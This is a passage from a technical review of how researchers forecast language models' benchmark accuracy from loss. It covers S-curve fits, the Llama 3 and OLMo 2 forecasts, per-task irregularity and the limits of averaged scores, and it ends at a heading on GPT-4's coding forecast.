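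Some benchmark averages are still very regular. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted smooth curves to the accuracy of models they had trained at Apple on one mixture of data, then predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 points over all their twelve benchmarks and 0.7 points on ARC Challenge, the benchmark on which only about 40% of questions had a strong correlation after rescaling.

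The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and Apple's accuracy figures for ARC Challenge include a length correction. Still, the comparison is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the claim that shifts never average out. Krajewski and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's GPT-4 report described the same contrast for coding problems, where performance on individual problems could worsen with scale while the average followed a smooth trend.

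A forecaster also cannot count on average accuracy changing smoothly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Whether shifts cancel across questions seems to depend on the benchmark and the models, particularly on whether the questions' errors have a common cause.

### What task loss leaves out

Cloze-form task loss belongs at the start of the chain because correcting it for answer length does not change how strongly it correlates with compute on a single question. It is the most predictable quantity in the chain because it does not include the probabilities of the wrong answers. Accuracy depends on those probabilities too, so two models with equal task loss can have different accuracies.

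A two-step forecast through task loss therefore relies on the assumption that, as the correct answers become more likely, the probability on the wrong ones will keep changing as it did among the small models. This relationship only has to hold overall, so the forecaster does not need to know the probability of each wrong answer.

Experiments on choosing training data suggest that much of the predictive signal from small models doesn't depend on whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. *DataDecide* (2025) tested which measurements on small models best predict which dataset will produce the better large model. At most small scales, the length-corrected probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the listed answers did at least as well as any other measure, even though the total doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Small models probably differ mainly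 in how well they predict text like the benchmark's. Once compute was within a factor of ten of the target, accuracy and measures that penalize probability on wrong answers tended to overtake these two measures.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests an obvious remedy, which is to include the wrong answers in the loss. The study used models with up to 1.3 billion parameters to forecast the cloze-form accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model, once through ordinary task loss and once through a loss that accounts for incorrect answers. Including the wrong answers raised the relative error from 0.7% to 20.2% on MMLU and from 2.5% to 10.5% on HellaSwag, but lowered it from 7.8% to 0.2% on OpenBookQA. Each version did better on four of the eight benchmarks. A loss that is closer to accuracy can make accuracy easier to predict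 from the loss and still give a worse forecast, if the loss itself becomes harder to predict.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question. Such trends may exist, since the probabilities of correct and incorrect options rise together on several benchmarks. But the probabilities vary so widely that the researchers leave open whether anyone could extrapolate the trends. Their analysis also covers only multiple-choice tests, so it does not show what weakens the link between performance and compute when a model writes its own answer.

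### Easy and hard questions that move in opposite directions

Average accuracy can also stay flat while accuracy on individual questions changes a lot. If accuracy falls from 25% to 15% on half of the questions and rises from 25% to 35% on the other half, the benchmark score remains at 25%. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that something like this happens before many sudden jumps in accuracy.

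They used 56 public models, from families such as Pythia, Llama and Qwen, and studied six tasks with apparent jumps, including MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian. For each task, they chose the amount of compute at which accuracy starts to rise, about 3 × 10²² operations for MMLU. They then sorted the questions into ten levels of difficulty according to how well the models below that point did on them. Their score was a variant of the Brier score that uses only the choice probability of the correct answer, p:

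score = −(1 − p)²

A score of 0 is perfect and −1 is the worst possible.

On hard questions, performance first got worse with scale and then improved, forming a U-shaped curve. On easy questions, it improved, got worse, and then improved steadily. These opposing trends roughly canceled out at first, so average performance stayed flat. It rose sharply once both groups were improving.

Tempting wrong answers can explain the dip on hard questions. A very weak model spreads its probability over the options almost at random. A somewhat better model favors "sunlight" because the word is associated with photosynthesis, even though the question asks about something else. Only a still better model corrects this mistake. Wu and Lo describe the model in the middle stage as distracted.

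They also rescored the questions without rescaling the probabilities to sum to one over the listed options. On arithmetic and the Persian questions, performance no longer got worse at any stage, which is good evidence that the wrong answers had caused the decline. The scores without rescaling were also easier to predict on these two tasks, but their linear correlation with accuracy was weaker.

| Task | Correlation with accuracy, rescaled | Correlation with accuracy, not rescaled |
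|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Arithmetic | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Persian questions | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Wu and Lo grouped questions by difficulty using the same small models whose curves they then plotted, so a question may count as easy only because those models happened to favor the right option. One of the easiest MMLU questions asks which of four foods is made from cacao seeds. Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million and 1 billion parameters gave "chocolate" probabilities of 37%, 71% and 32%. It seems unlikely that the largest model gave the lowest probability because it knew less about chocolate.

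Chocolate was option C, and the correct answer is C or D in all six of the easy MMLU questions that the paper prints as examples. If the models answered by letter, which is the Harness's default for MMLU, a small model's preference for those letters would make such questions look easy. The advantage would disappear in a larger model with a different preference. Six selected questions are not enough to show whether this happened, but a forecaster could check by shuffling the options. A preference for certain letters poorly explains the results on arithmetic and the Persian questions. On the hard questions in those two sets, the models gave every option a probability close to zero, so the researchers probably scored the full answer texts rather than the letters.

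The pattern is weak or absent on some tasks. On a BIG-Bench task about analogies, the U-shape was very mild and overall accuracy declined slightly with scale. On three tasks without a sudden jump, including ARC and HellaSwag, performance improved steadily on most groups of questions and the opposing curves did not appear. Wu and Lo suggest that models learn to answer such questions gradually and do not later lose the ability.

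## Llama 3 and OLMo 2: forecasting accuracy through the loss on correct answers

Task loss follows scale more closely than accuracy does because it leaves out the wrong answers. Several developers therefore extrapolate a loss and then convert it into accuracy. Meta did this for its Llama 3 models in 2024. Later that year, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI published a more detailed test on two of the institute's open OLMo 2 models.

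### The loss formula and the S-curve

For each benchmark, the forecaster does the following:

1. Train a set of small models that differ in size and amount of training text, but otherwise follow the recipe of the planned model.
2. Score every model on the benchmark and record both its task loss and its accuracy.
3. Fit a formula that gives task loss from parameters and tokens, and an S-shaped curve that gives accuracy from task loss.
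4. Put the planned model's parameters and tokens into the loss formula, then read the accuracy off the S-curve at the resulting loss.

Bhagia and colleagues, who ran the OLMo test, fit these two equations:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

accuracy(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

The loss formula has the same form as the Hoffmann formula, but L is the task loss of one benchmark, so the forecaster must refit all five constants for each benchmark. In the S-curve, b is the accuracy of a model with a very high loss, which should be close to chance. The accuracy ceiling is b + a, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between b and the ceiling, and k sets how steep the curve is.

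Suppose the fits for a four-option benchmark give E = 0.50 bits per byte, b = 0.25, a = 0.70, k = 10 and L₀ = 0.80. If the planned model's limited size adds 0.06 to the loss and its limited data add 0.04, the forecast loss is 0.60. The forecast accuracy is then 0.25 + 0.70/(1 + e^(−2)), or 87%.

Splitting the forecast into two fits allows each to use different models. The loss formula has to be fitted to models trained with the planned recipe, but these can all score at chance. The S-curve has to be fitted to models with a wide range of accuracies, which can be checkpoints or even another developer's models, as long as they lie on the same curve.

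### How an error in loss becomes an error in accuracy

The S-curve makes some errors in the forecast loss larger and almost removes others. The next table uses the same invented curve and assumes the loss formula always overestimates loss by 0.03 bits per byte.

| True task loss | True accuracy | Forecast accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 25.5% | 25.3% | 0.1 |
| 1.00 | 33.3% | 31.4% | 2.0 |
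| 0.80 | 60.0% | 54.8% | 5.2 |
| 0.60 | 86.7% | 84.2% | 2.5 |
| 0.30 | 94.5% | 94.4% | 0.2 |

The slope of the curve explains the pattern. If s is the fraction of the rise from b to the ceiling that a model has completed, accuracy changes by a × k × s × (1 − s) per unit of loss. This is largest at s = 1/2, where it equals a × k/4. In the example, an error of 0.01 bits per byte in the loss forecast shifts the accuracy forecast by 1.75 points at the midpoint and by almost nothing at either end. A forecast of a score near chance or near the ceiling can therefore look accurate even if the underlying loss forecast was poor.

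The S-curve itself can also be wrong, and small models may give no sign of it. When L is well above L₀, the exponential in the formula is much larger than 1, so that approximately

accuracy ≈ b + a × e^(kL₀) × e^(−kL)

Here a and L₀ appear only in the product a × e^(kL₀). Data from this region can determine that product, but not a and L₀ separately. For example, halving a and raising L₀ from 0.80 to 0.87 gives almost the same accuracies at high loss but a much lower ceiling.

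| Task loss | Curve with a 95% ceiling | Curve with a 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1.1 | 28.3% | 28.2% |
| 0.8 | 60.0% | 48.4% |
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 59.2% |

On a test with 1,000 questions, random sampling alone shifts an accuracy of 28% by about 1.4 points. A forecaster whose small models all have losses above 1.1 cannot tell these curves apart, even though they differ by more than 30 points at a loss of 0.5. This is probably one reason why, as Truong and colleagues note, the fitted S-curve is sensitive to the starting values given to the fitting program. When many combinations of constants fit almost equally well, the one the program returns can depend on the starting values.

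### Llama 3: a forecast near the ceiling

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the benchmark results of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Meta first trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations for each. For each amount of compute, it fitted a parabola to the validation losses of models of different sizes and took the size at the lowest point as the best.

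Using only these compute-optimal models, they fitted a straight line to length-normalized task loss against training compute. They could leave parameter and token counts out of the formula because compute determines both once the split between them is fixed.

To fit the S-curve, the Llama 3 team added the older Llama 2 models. The 405-billion-parameter model took almost 50 times as much compute as the largest of these, which therefore took roughly 8 × 10²³ operations. The team had to extend the loss line to 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run, but the S-curve only to about 50 times the compute of the largest model used to fit it. Without Llama 2, they would have had to extend the S-curve 3,800-fold too.

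This shortcut relies on the two families sharing one S-curve, although Meta trained them on different data and with different tokenizers. Measuring the loss per character or byte would correct for the different tokenizers, but models trained on different data could still give different probabilities to wrong answers at the same task loss.

Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and writes that it only slightly underestimated the final model's performance. The report shows the forecast for a single benchmark, ARC Challenge. The fine-tuned version of the model scores 96.9% there, so the target was close to the ceiling, where an error in the forecast loss has little effect on the predicted accuracy. On the invented curve above, overestimating a true loss of 0.30 by 0.10 would change the predicted accuracy by only 0.8 points. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, would have been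 a harder test, since the same fine-tuned model scores 51.1% on it.

Meta also used small models to choose its training data. The team trained several small models on each candidate mixture, predicted how well a large model trained on it would perform, and then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture to check.

### The OLMo 2 model ladder

Bhagia and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks and two target models, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained on 5 trillion. Their small models, which they call a ladder, come in four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters). They trained each size on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the compute-optimal amount of text, which they take as 20 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND shortcut, the 16 runs took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 1% of the compute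 used for the two targets.

Varying the amount of text allowed them to fit parameters and tokens separately, whereas Meta's line uses only compute. This was necessary because developers now train most models on far more text than is compute-optimal, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The 7-billion-parameter target was trained on about 29 times the compute-optimal amount of text and the 13-billion-parameter one on about 19 times, and these multiples were also outside the ladder's range. Training the two targets took about 80 and 190 times as much compute as the largest ladder run.

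On four of the benchmarks, the forecasts came within 2 points of the actual accuracy for both targets. On the other four, Bhagia and colleagues report an average error of 6.9 points. The average error over all eight is therefore between about 3.5 and 4.5 points.

Models with about a billion parameters score above chance on MMLU in cloze form but not in letter form, so with cloze scoring the ladder had points on the rising part of the S-curve. But the OLMo 2 report gives only letter-form scores for MMLU, so the forecast was for a different score from the one the developers published.

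Bhagia and colleagues also looked for a way to tell when the forecasts would fail. They measured how much task loss and accuracy varied over the last few checkpoints of the target models, and benchmarks with more variation often had larger forecast errors. Some of this error is unavoidable, because if a model's accuracy moves by 2 points from one checkpoint to the next, no smooth curve can reliably predict its final score more closely than that. Similar noise in the small models shifts the fitted constants, and extrapolation magnifies the resulting error.

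However, noise in the target's score is unlikely to account for all of the 6.9-point average error. On a test with only 500 questions, random sampling shifts an accuracy of 60% by about 2.2 points. The rest must come from the fits, either from noise in the ladder models or from equations that do not hold at the targets' scale. Bhagia and colleagues found that predictions tended to get worse when they used less compute and trained fewer ladder models, changes that would aggravate either problem.

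Besides including the wrong answers in the loss, they tried replacing parameters and tokens with compute, replacing task loss with loss on general text, and predicting accuracy in a single step. Each change helped on some benchmarks. They kept the original version because it worked best on MMLU and HellaSwag, the benchmarks they cared about most. That choice was reasonable for their purposes, but it is weak evidence that task loss is the best middle step in general, because they could compare the versions only after training the target models.

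### Pretraining loss as the middle step

Fitting a separate loss formula for every benchmark takes work, and the task loss of a small model can be noisy. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, use one loss for all benchmarks. They call it pretraining loss, though they measured it on a held-out mix of general text, code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Their equations are simpler than those for the OLMo ladder:

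L(C) = (C/C₀)^(−α)

accuracy(L) = w₀ + w₁ × L

Here C₀, α, w₀ and w₁ are fitted constants, and w₁ is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls. The loss formula puts no lower limit on loss and the straight line puts no upper limit on accuracy, so both must fail eventually. This may not matter over a short extrapolation.

The team, from the University of Illinois and Amazon, trained 12 small models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters to forecast the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On most of their benchmarks, a model needed more than about 5 × 10²⁰ training operations to do better than guessing, and only three of the small models were useful for fitting accuracy directly to compute. They got more data by saving 30 checkpoints per run, relying on Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss score similarly, whatever their size or stage of training.

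They then discarded every checkpoint that scored less than 5 points above chance. This removes the flat stretch before the loss threshold, where a straight line would fit badly. The cutoff may also introduce a small bias, because some checkpoints near it pass only by luck. Their scores raise the high-loss end of the line and make it flatter, which lowers the forecast for a better model.

On six benchmarks, including HellaSwag, ARC Challenge and the programming test HumanEval, the forecasts had relative errors of at most 5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for the 13-billion-parameter one. For a model that scores 60%, a relative error of 10% is 6 points. The two models took only about 5 and 10 times as much compute as the largest of the small models, a much smaller extrapolation than in the OLMo or Llama 3 forecasts.

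On MMLU, all the small models scored at chance, so the cutoff excluded all their checkpoints. Chen and colleagues had to forecast the larger model from checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, with a relative error of 3.5%. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took about half as much compute as training the target, so the method saved little compute on this benchmark.

They also tried Meta's procedure on their own models and found that it did not predict accuracy well. They suggest that Llama 2 gave Meta far more points for fitting its S-curve, and that models trained with more compute are more likely to score above chance. This agrees with the calculation above, in which points near chance did not determine the upper part of the curve. A straight line needs fewer points because it has only two constants to fit, but using one means assuming that accuracy will keep rising at the same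 rate.

The forecasts got worse when the team replaced the single loss with five, one for each kind of text, and used a small neural network to convert them into accuracy. All the models had trained on the same mixture, so the five losses rose and fell together and added almost no information, but the error in each one carried over into the accuracy forecast.

### ByteDance's test on a 70-billion-parameter model

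A team at ByteDance later applied Chen and colleagues' method to a larger model. For *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), they trained nine models with the same design and data, the smallest with 122 million parameters. They used eight to forecast the benchmark accuracy of the ninth, which has 70 billion. Most of the benchmarks require the model to write out an answer.

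| Benchmark | What it tests | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school math word problems | 9.4 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 7.0 |
| TriviaQA | factual questions | 5.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 5.6 |
| MBPP | short programming tasks | 5.5 |
| DROP | reading with simple calculations | 5.4 |
| BBH | difficult BIG-Bench tasks | 2.3 |
| AGIEval | human entrance and licensing exams | 1.4 |

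The average error was 5.3 points. The comparison probably understates the method's accuracy, because the ByteDance team was introducing a competing method and had little reason to tune this one. But one of the direct forecasts the team tried also did better, and Krajewski and colleagues likewise found two-step fits less accurate and more sensitive to which models were included.

The error on a given benchmark could change from one target model to another. Xu and colleagues also forecast the accuracy of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters (here 32 billion) for each token. The error on MATH fell from 7.0 to 0.6 points, while the error on AGIEval rose from 1.4 to 7.2. A developer who used the errors on one model to decide which forecasts to trust on the next would have chosen wrongly for both benchmarks.

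Xu and colleagues question the assumption that models with equal loss have equal accuracy. On C-Eval, their smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones with the same training loss, whereas Du and colleagues' three model sizes had all followed the same curve. On GSM8K, models trained with a cosine learning rate schedule always scored lower than models trained with a constant rate to the same loss. Xu and colleagues suggest that a low learning rate favors memorizing over generalizing, but the difference in scores alone can't establish this.

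Whatever the cause, both differences affect a line fitted to checkpoints of small models, because these checkpoints come from models smaller than the target and from the middle of training, when the learning rate is still high. If such models do better at a given loss, the line should overestimate the accuracy of a large, finished model. On MATH and MMLU-Pro, however, the forecast was too low. Accuracy on these benchmarks may have begun to rise faster beyond the range of the small models, and a straight line would miss that change.

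### Newer uses by model developers

The Delphi models come from Marin, an open project for training language models. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the team announced a forecast of its largest model's final loss before training it. That model has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ operations to train. The forecast was based on runs with 300 times less compute and was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

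For MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, Marin forecasts accuracy in two steps. It first predicts bits per byte for written answers, or the log-probability of the options for multiple choice, and then uses an S-curve to convert that prediction to accuracy. According to Marin, accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ operations. The runs behind the loss forecast would have ended at about 3 × 10²⁰, so they could not have shown how the curve rises. Marin fits the curve on models from outside the Delphi family, as Meta did with Llama 2. The 0.2% error therefore applies only to the loss forecast and does not cover any difference between the outside models and Delphi.

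*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports the Delphi models' accuracy on GSM8K, which showed almost no signal up to 10²² operations and then reached 25.9% for the largest model. Accuracy is hardest to forecast through a loss in the middle of such a rise, because the S-curve relating loss to accuracy is steep there.

Other researchers use the method to compare training datasets. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes a way to clean web text, fits both steps to small models trained on each dataset and forecasts how larger models would perform. It uses validation loss to link the two steps and fixes the lower end of the S-curve, so there is one fewer constant to fit. If a reliable accuracy is available for a model of, say, a billion parameters, the fit can give that point extra weight.

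A forecaster may not need the S-curve to rank datasets on a single benchmark. If all the datasets share one curve, the one with the lowest forecast loss also has the highest forecast accuracy, so ranking by loss gives the same order. The curve matters when the forecaster averages accuracy over several benchmarks, because the same fall in loss raises accuracy more where the curve is steep. It also matters if each dataset has its own curve, but then errors in the fitted curves can change the ranking.

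Few forecasts include an estimate of their own error. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which also compares datasets with a two-step forecast, estimates its error with the bootstrap. It repeats the fit on many random resamples of the data and carries each fit through both steps, which gives a range of forecast accuracies. The range reflects how much the fitted constants depend on the particular models in the sample. It would not reveal a ceiling that none of those models had come close to, because no resample would contain evidence of it.

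## Forty-six tasks and their average: the same data read in two ways

Forecasts for a single benchmark often miss by several points. Gadre and colleagues instead forecast the average over many tasks, and their small errors are some of the best evidence that loss can predict accuracy. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Lourie, Hu and Cho, later examined the same models' scores task by task and found a regular trend on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%). Both results can be true, because an average can follow a smooth curve even when most of the tasks in it do not.

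### An exponential law for average error

Gadre and colleagues trained their 104 models on C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Of these models, 95 have between 11 million and 411 million parameters, and the other nine have 1.4 or 6.9 billion. On 17 of the 46 tasks, the average error rate (one minus accuracy) followed the law

Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL)

where L is the validation loss on C4 and ε is the error of a model with a very high loss. The constants k and γ determine how fast the error falls as loss improves. For the models trained on RedPajama, the fit gave ε = 0.857, k = 2.21 and γ = 0.715.

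| Loss on C4, nats | Average error under the law | Drop from the row above, points |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 73.0% | |
| 3.5 | 67.6% | 5.4 |
| 3.0 | 59.8% | 7.8 |
| 2.5 | 48.7% | 11.1 |

Each half-nat drop in loss lowers the error by about 1.4 times as much as the one before. For accuracy, the law is the same exponential that the S-curve approaches at high loss, so it can describe the lower part of an S-curve but not its ceiling. The fitted values of ε for the three datasets, 85% to 87%, are also plausible, since a model that guessed on the multiple-choice tasks and failed all the others would have an average error of 81%.

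For their two-step forecasts, Gadre and colleagues fitted the error law to the five runs used for the loss forecast and a sixth with 1.4 billion parameters. The sixth run raised the total compute from 2.4 × 10¹⁹ to 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. The table shows how much it affected the forecast for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The forecast errors are relative, so a 10% error in predicting an error rate of 48% is 4.8 percentage points.

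| Training data | Forecast error with the 1.4-billion-parameter run | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 0.42% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 10.64% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 15.79% |

The forecasts did much better than an assumption of no change. Under the RedPajama fit, the average error falls from about 56% for the 1.4-billion-parameter run to about 48% for the larger model. Assuming no change would have overestimated the larger model's error by about 17%.

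The 0.05% result must be partly luck, though. It corresponds to about 0.02 points of average error, while a single answer on Novel Concepts, one of the 17 tasks, shifts the average by 0.18 points because that task has only 32 questions. The 2.94% error on RefinedWeb and the 3.6% error for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens are better indications of the method's accuracy.

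### Why single tasks were harder

The same procedure gave much larger errors on individual tasks. Besides the misses on HellaSwag, the predicted error rate was off by 5% to 29% on ARC-Easy and by 14% to 17% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

The 1.4-billion-parameter run greatly improved the forecast of the average, but it made 8 of the 12 published single-task forecasts worse. Leaving it out cut the error on HellaSwag for RefinedWeb from 82% to 7% and the error on ARC-Easy for C4 from 29% to 1%, but raised the error on OpenBookQA for C4 from 17% to 96%. A run closer to the target should normally improve a forecast, so these swings suggest that the fits were unstable. Each curve has three constants and was fitted to only six runs. If most of those runs score near chance on a task, the steepness of its curve depends almost entirely on the largest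 run.

Gadre and colleagues observe that ARC-Easy follows the exponential law when all their models are plotted, yet the forecast from six runs missed by up to 29%.

Averaging reduces this problem to the extent that the errors are independent. If each of 17 scores varies randomly by 3 points, their average varies by only about 0.7, so its curve is much easier to fit.

### Did the choice of tasks make the average smooth?

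Gadre and colleagues kept only the tasks on which a 154-million-parameter model scored at least 10 points above chance, which removed 29 of the 46. A critic could suspect that they got a smooth average by discarding the difficult cases.

They checked this by varying the cutoff. The forecast error for the 6.9-billion-parameter model stayed below 10% for cutoffs under 35 points and remained fairly stable even with only 6 tasks left. With all 46 tasks, the error was below 3%. Selection therefore does not explain why the average was predictable.

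The result for all 46 tasks is less impressive than it looks, however, because tasks that stay at chance are easy to forecast. Suppose 28 tasks stay at a chance error rate of 70%, as forecast, and the other 18 fall to 40% when the forecast was 44%. The forecast is then 10% too high for each of those 18 tasks, but only 2.7% too high for the average error rate across all 46.

The cutoff was also a weak filter for short tests, because a test was kept if just one model scored high enough. The 104 models include 24 with 154 million parameters. If all of them had guessed independently on Novel Concepts, the probability of at least one passing the cutoff would have been about 87%.

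Later work suggests that averaging is not always best. *Signal and Noise* (2025) used the small models from the OLMo ladder to forecast the scores of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 30 tasks. Some single tasks were easier to predict than the averages, and their scores fluctuated less. An average that includes very noisy tasks can be worse than its best members. The study recommends relying on tasks with both low forecast error and little noise in the score being predicted.

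### Six kinds of curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted accuracy against loss for each of the 46 tasks and sorted the curves into six classes. The table gives invented accuracies on a four-option test for five models, listed in order of falling loss.

| Class | What happens as loss falls | Example accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | accuracy rises with little variation around the trend | 27, 31, 36, 43, 51% |
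| Inverse | accuracy falls | 30, 28, 26, 23, 20% |
| Nonmonotonic | accuracy switches between rising and falling | 25, 32, 28, 24, 34% |
| Noisy | accuracy rises but varies greatly around the trend | 25, 37, 29, 46, 38% |
| Trendless | accuracy is flat, or too noisy to show a trend | 26, 24, 25, 27, 24% |
| Breakthrough | accuracy is flat, rises abruptly and levels off | 25, 25, 26, 58, 60% |

CommonsenseQA is one of the nonmonotonic tasks. Gadre and colleagues had already noticed some of the other patterns. Accuracy on a BIG-Bench task about computer-science algorithms improves suddenly, while accuracy on MathQA, a multiple-choice math test, stays near chance. Inverse scaling can occur when better models choose a tempting wrong answer more often, as happened at first on the hard questions that Wu and Lo studied. A curve may be noisy because the test has few questions. On a 60-question test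 such as WinoGender, which checks for gender bias, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

### What the 39% counts

Lourie, Hu and Cho assigned the classes by eye. They argue that researchers would disagree about formal criteria too, and they print a measure of fit (R²) beside each curve so that readers can judge. Another team might still move several tasks between "noisy" and "predictable", so the 39% is rough.

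It also depends on which shapes count as predictable. A steady decline is classed as inverse, although a forecaster could extrapolate it with a falling curve. Breakthrough tasks are not necessarily unpredictable either. The class contains S-shaped curves, and an earlier version of the paper describes its tasks as better fitted by a sigmoid, the shape used in the Llama 3 and OLMo forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also concludes that no single family of formulas seems to cover all the ways tasks improve.

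Many of the 28 irregular tasks were probably too hard for these models. Of the 46 tasks, 29 failed the 10-point cutoff and only 18 were predictable, so at least 11 of the irregular tasks, and possibly as many as 27, failed it. The cutoff applies only to models with 154 million parameters, but over 90% of the models had 411 million or fewer. A flat curve in this range is a failure for a forecaster, but it is much weaker evidence that the relationship between loss and accuracy is erratic.

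Short tests add to the irregularity. Fifteen of the 46 tasks have fewer than 300 questions, and two have only 32. At a true accuracy of 25%, sampling noise is about 3 points on a test with 230 questions and nearly 8 points on one with 32. Some curves would look noisy or trendless even if the models were improving steadily.

The answer format may have had a similar effect. The published task list labels 31 of the 46 tasks "multiple choice", without distinguishing letter form from cloze form. The MMLU scores are near chance, as expected for models of this size answering in letter form. MMLU counts as two of the 46 tasks because the models took it with and without solved examples. If other tasks used letters too, part of the irregularity comes from models that had not yet learned the format.

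At least one 154-million-parameter model scored 10 points above chance on CommonsenseQA's 1,221 questions, which is about eight times the sampling error. Small models therefore had a measurable signal on at least one of the irregular tasks, and neither a low score nor bad luck explains its irregularity.

The SIQA task had a simpler problem. LLM Foundry, the evaluation package Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments, contained wrong answers for it. Lourie, Hu and Cho say they exclude SIQA from their analysis for this reason, though their total of 46 tasks seems to include it.

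All these objections are reasons to think that 39% underestimates how often accuracy depends regularly on loss. But it could overestimate how often a forecast would succeed, because the classification describes curves through existing models and did not test predictions of a larger model's accuracy. ARC-Easy shows that a regular curve can still produce a poor forecast.

### Changing the validation text

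Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss on C4 text. When the researchers instead measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models did better at a given loss. On HellaSwag, the two groups did equally well at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models appeared far ahead at a given loss on code.

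The two comparisons use the same model scores and differ only in the horizontal axis. C4 is filtered for English text and contains very little code, while RedPajama includes source code. A C4 model therefore has to be much stronger overall to match a RedPajama model's loss on code. Comparing the two at equal code loss pairs a strong C4 model with a weak RedPajama model, so the C4 model answers more questions correctly.

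This reversal is a serious problem for ranking training datasets by such curves. It matters less for forecasts within one dataset, where the validation text stays fixed and the small models are trained on the same data as the large one. Gadre and colleagues fitted their error law to each dataset separately and warn that comparing models trained on different data by a single loss can mislead.

### The same task in two studies

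The final comparison used ten tasks found in both Gadre and colleagues' evaluations and the *DataDecide* project. Lourie, Hu and Cho measured the C4 loss of 200 *DataDecide* checkpoints, from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, to plot both sets of models on the same loss axis. Three of the ten tasks behaved differently.

| Task | Models from Gadre and colleagues | *DataDecide* models |
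|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | nonmonotonic | clean upward trend |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | upward trend | no visible trend |
| MMLU | upward trend | upward trend with a different shape and amount of noise |

The researchers explain the BoolQ result by noting that the *DataDecide* models cover too narrow a range of losses for the trend to show. A forecaster who has only a narrow range of losses can wrongly conclude that a task is unpredictable.

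CommonsenseQA is harder to explain. LLM Foundry gives it four answer options, one fewer than the original, and puts ten solved examples in the prompt, while the *DataDecide* evaluation uses five examples. The two packages also differ in their prompts and in whether they use letter or cloze form for some tasks, and the models differ in architecture. Lourie, Hu and Cho did not change these factors one at a time, so their comparison cannot identify the cause. It does show that an irregular curve is not necessarily a property of the task, so a forecaster who changes the evaluation has to check the trend again.

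### Irregular curves that models still share

The curve relating loss to accuracy can be irregular and still be nearly the same for every model. Lourie and colleagues, whose team includes two of the three researchers behind the 39% figure, reported such curves in their 2026 study of small-scale experiments. The curves differed greatly between benchmarks and did not always rise, but models with the same loss had similar scores on any given benchmark.

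This makes poor tuning an unlikely explanation for the irregular curves. A badly tuned model has a higher loss than it should, but if equal loss gives equal accuracy, the model still falls on the same curve.

Developers can also use this distinction to choose between two model designs without forecasting any benchmark. If both designs use the same training data and one reaches every loss with less compute, that design also reaches every score on the shared curve with less compute.

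### What the average can hide

A forecast of the average is useful for comparing planned training runs. Gadre and colleagues ranked nine models with at least 1.4 billion parameters by predicted average error, and the rank correlation with the actual order was 0.88. A developer could also use such a forecast to notice when a large run is doing worse than expected overall.

A forecast of the average is a poor way to detect a change in a particular ability. If accuracy on one of 46 tasks jumps from 25% to 75%, the average rises by only 1.1 points. When the average error is around 60%, that is a relative change of about 2%, which is within the forecast error that Gadre and colleagues report for all 46 tasks. A 20-point fall on one task would lower the average by 0.4 points. In both cases, the forecast could be accurate and still miss the change that a safety team most wanted to know about.

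The choice of tasks also limits what the average measures. HellaSwag counts twice among the 17 tasks, once with solved examples and once without. The 32 questions of Novel Concepts have as much weight as HellaSwag's 10,042. None of the 46 tasks resembles the hardest current tests. Patel and colleagues note that earlier work on forecasting accuracy had not covered reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

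## Forecasts that do without the average loss

A forecaster can fit a curve to accuracy itself and leave out the loss. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-4. Before it finished training the model, it used runs with up to 1,000 times less compute to predict how well the model would write code.

### GPT-4's coding forecast

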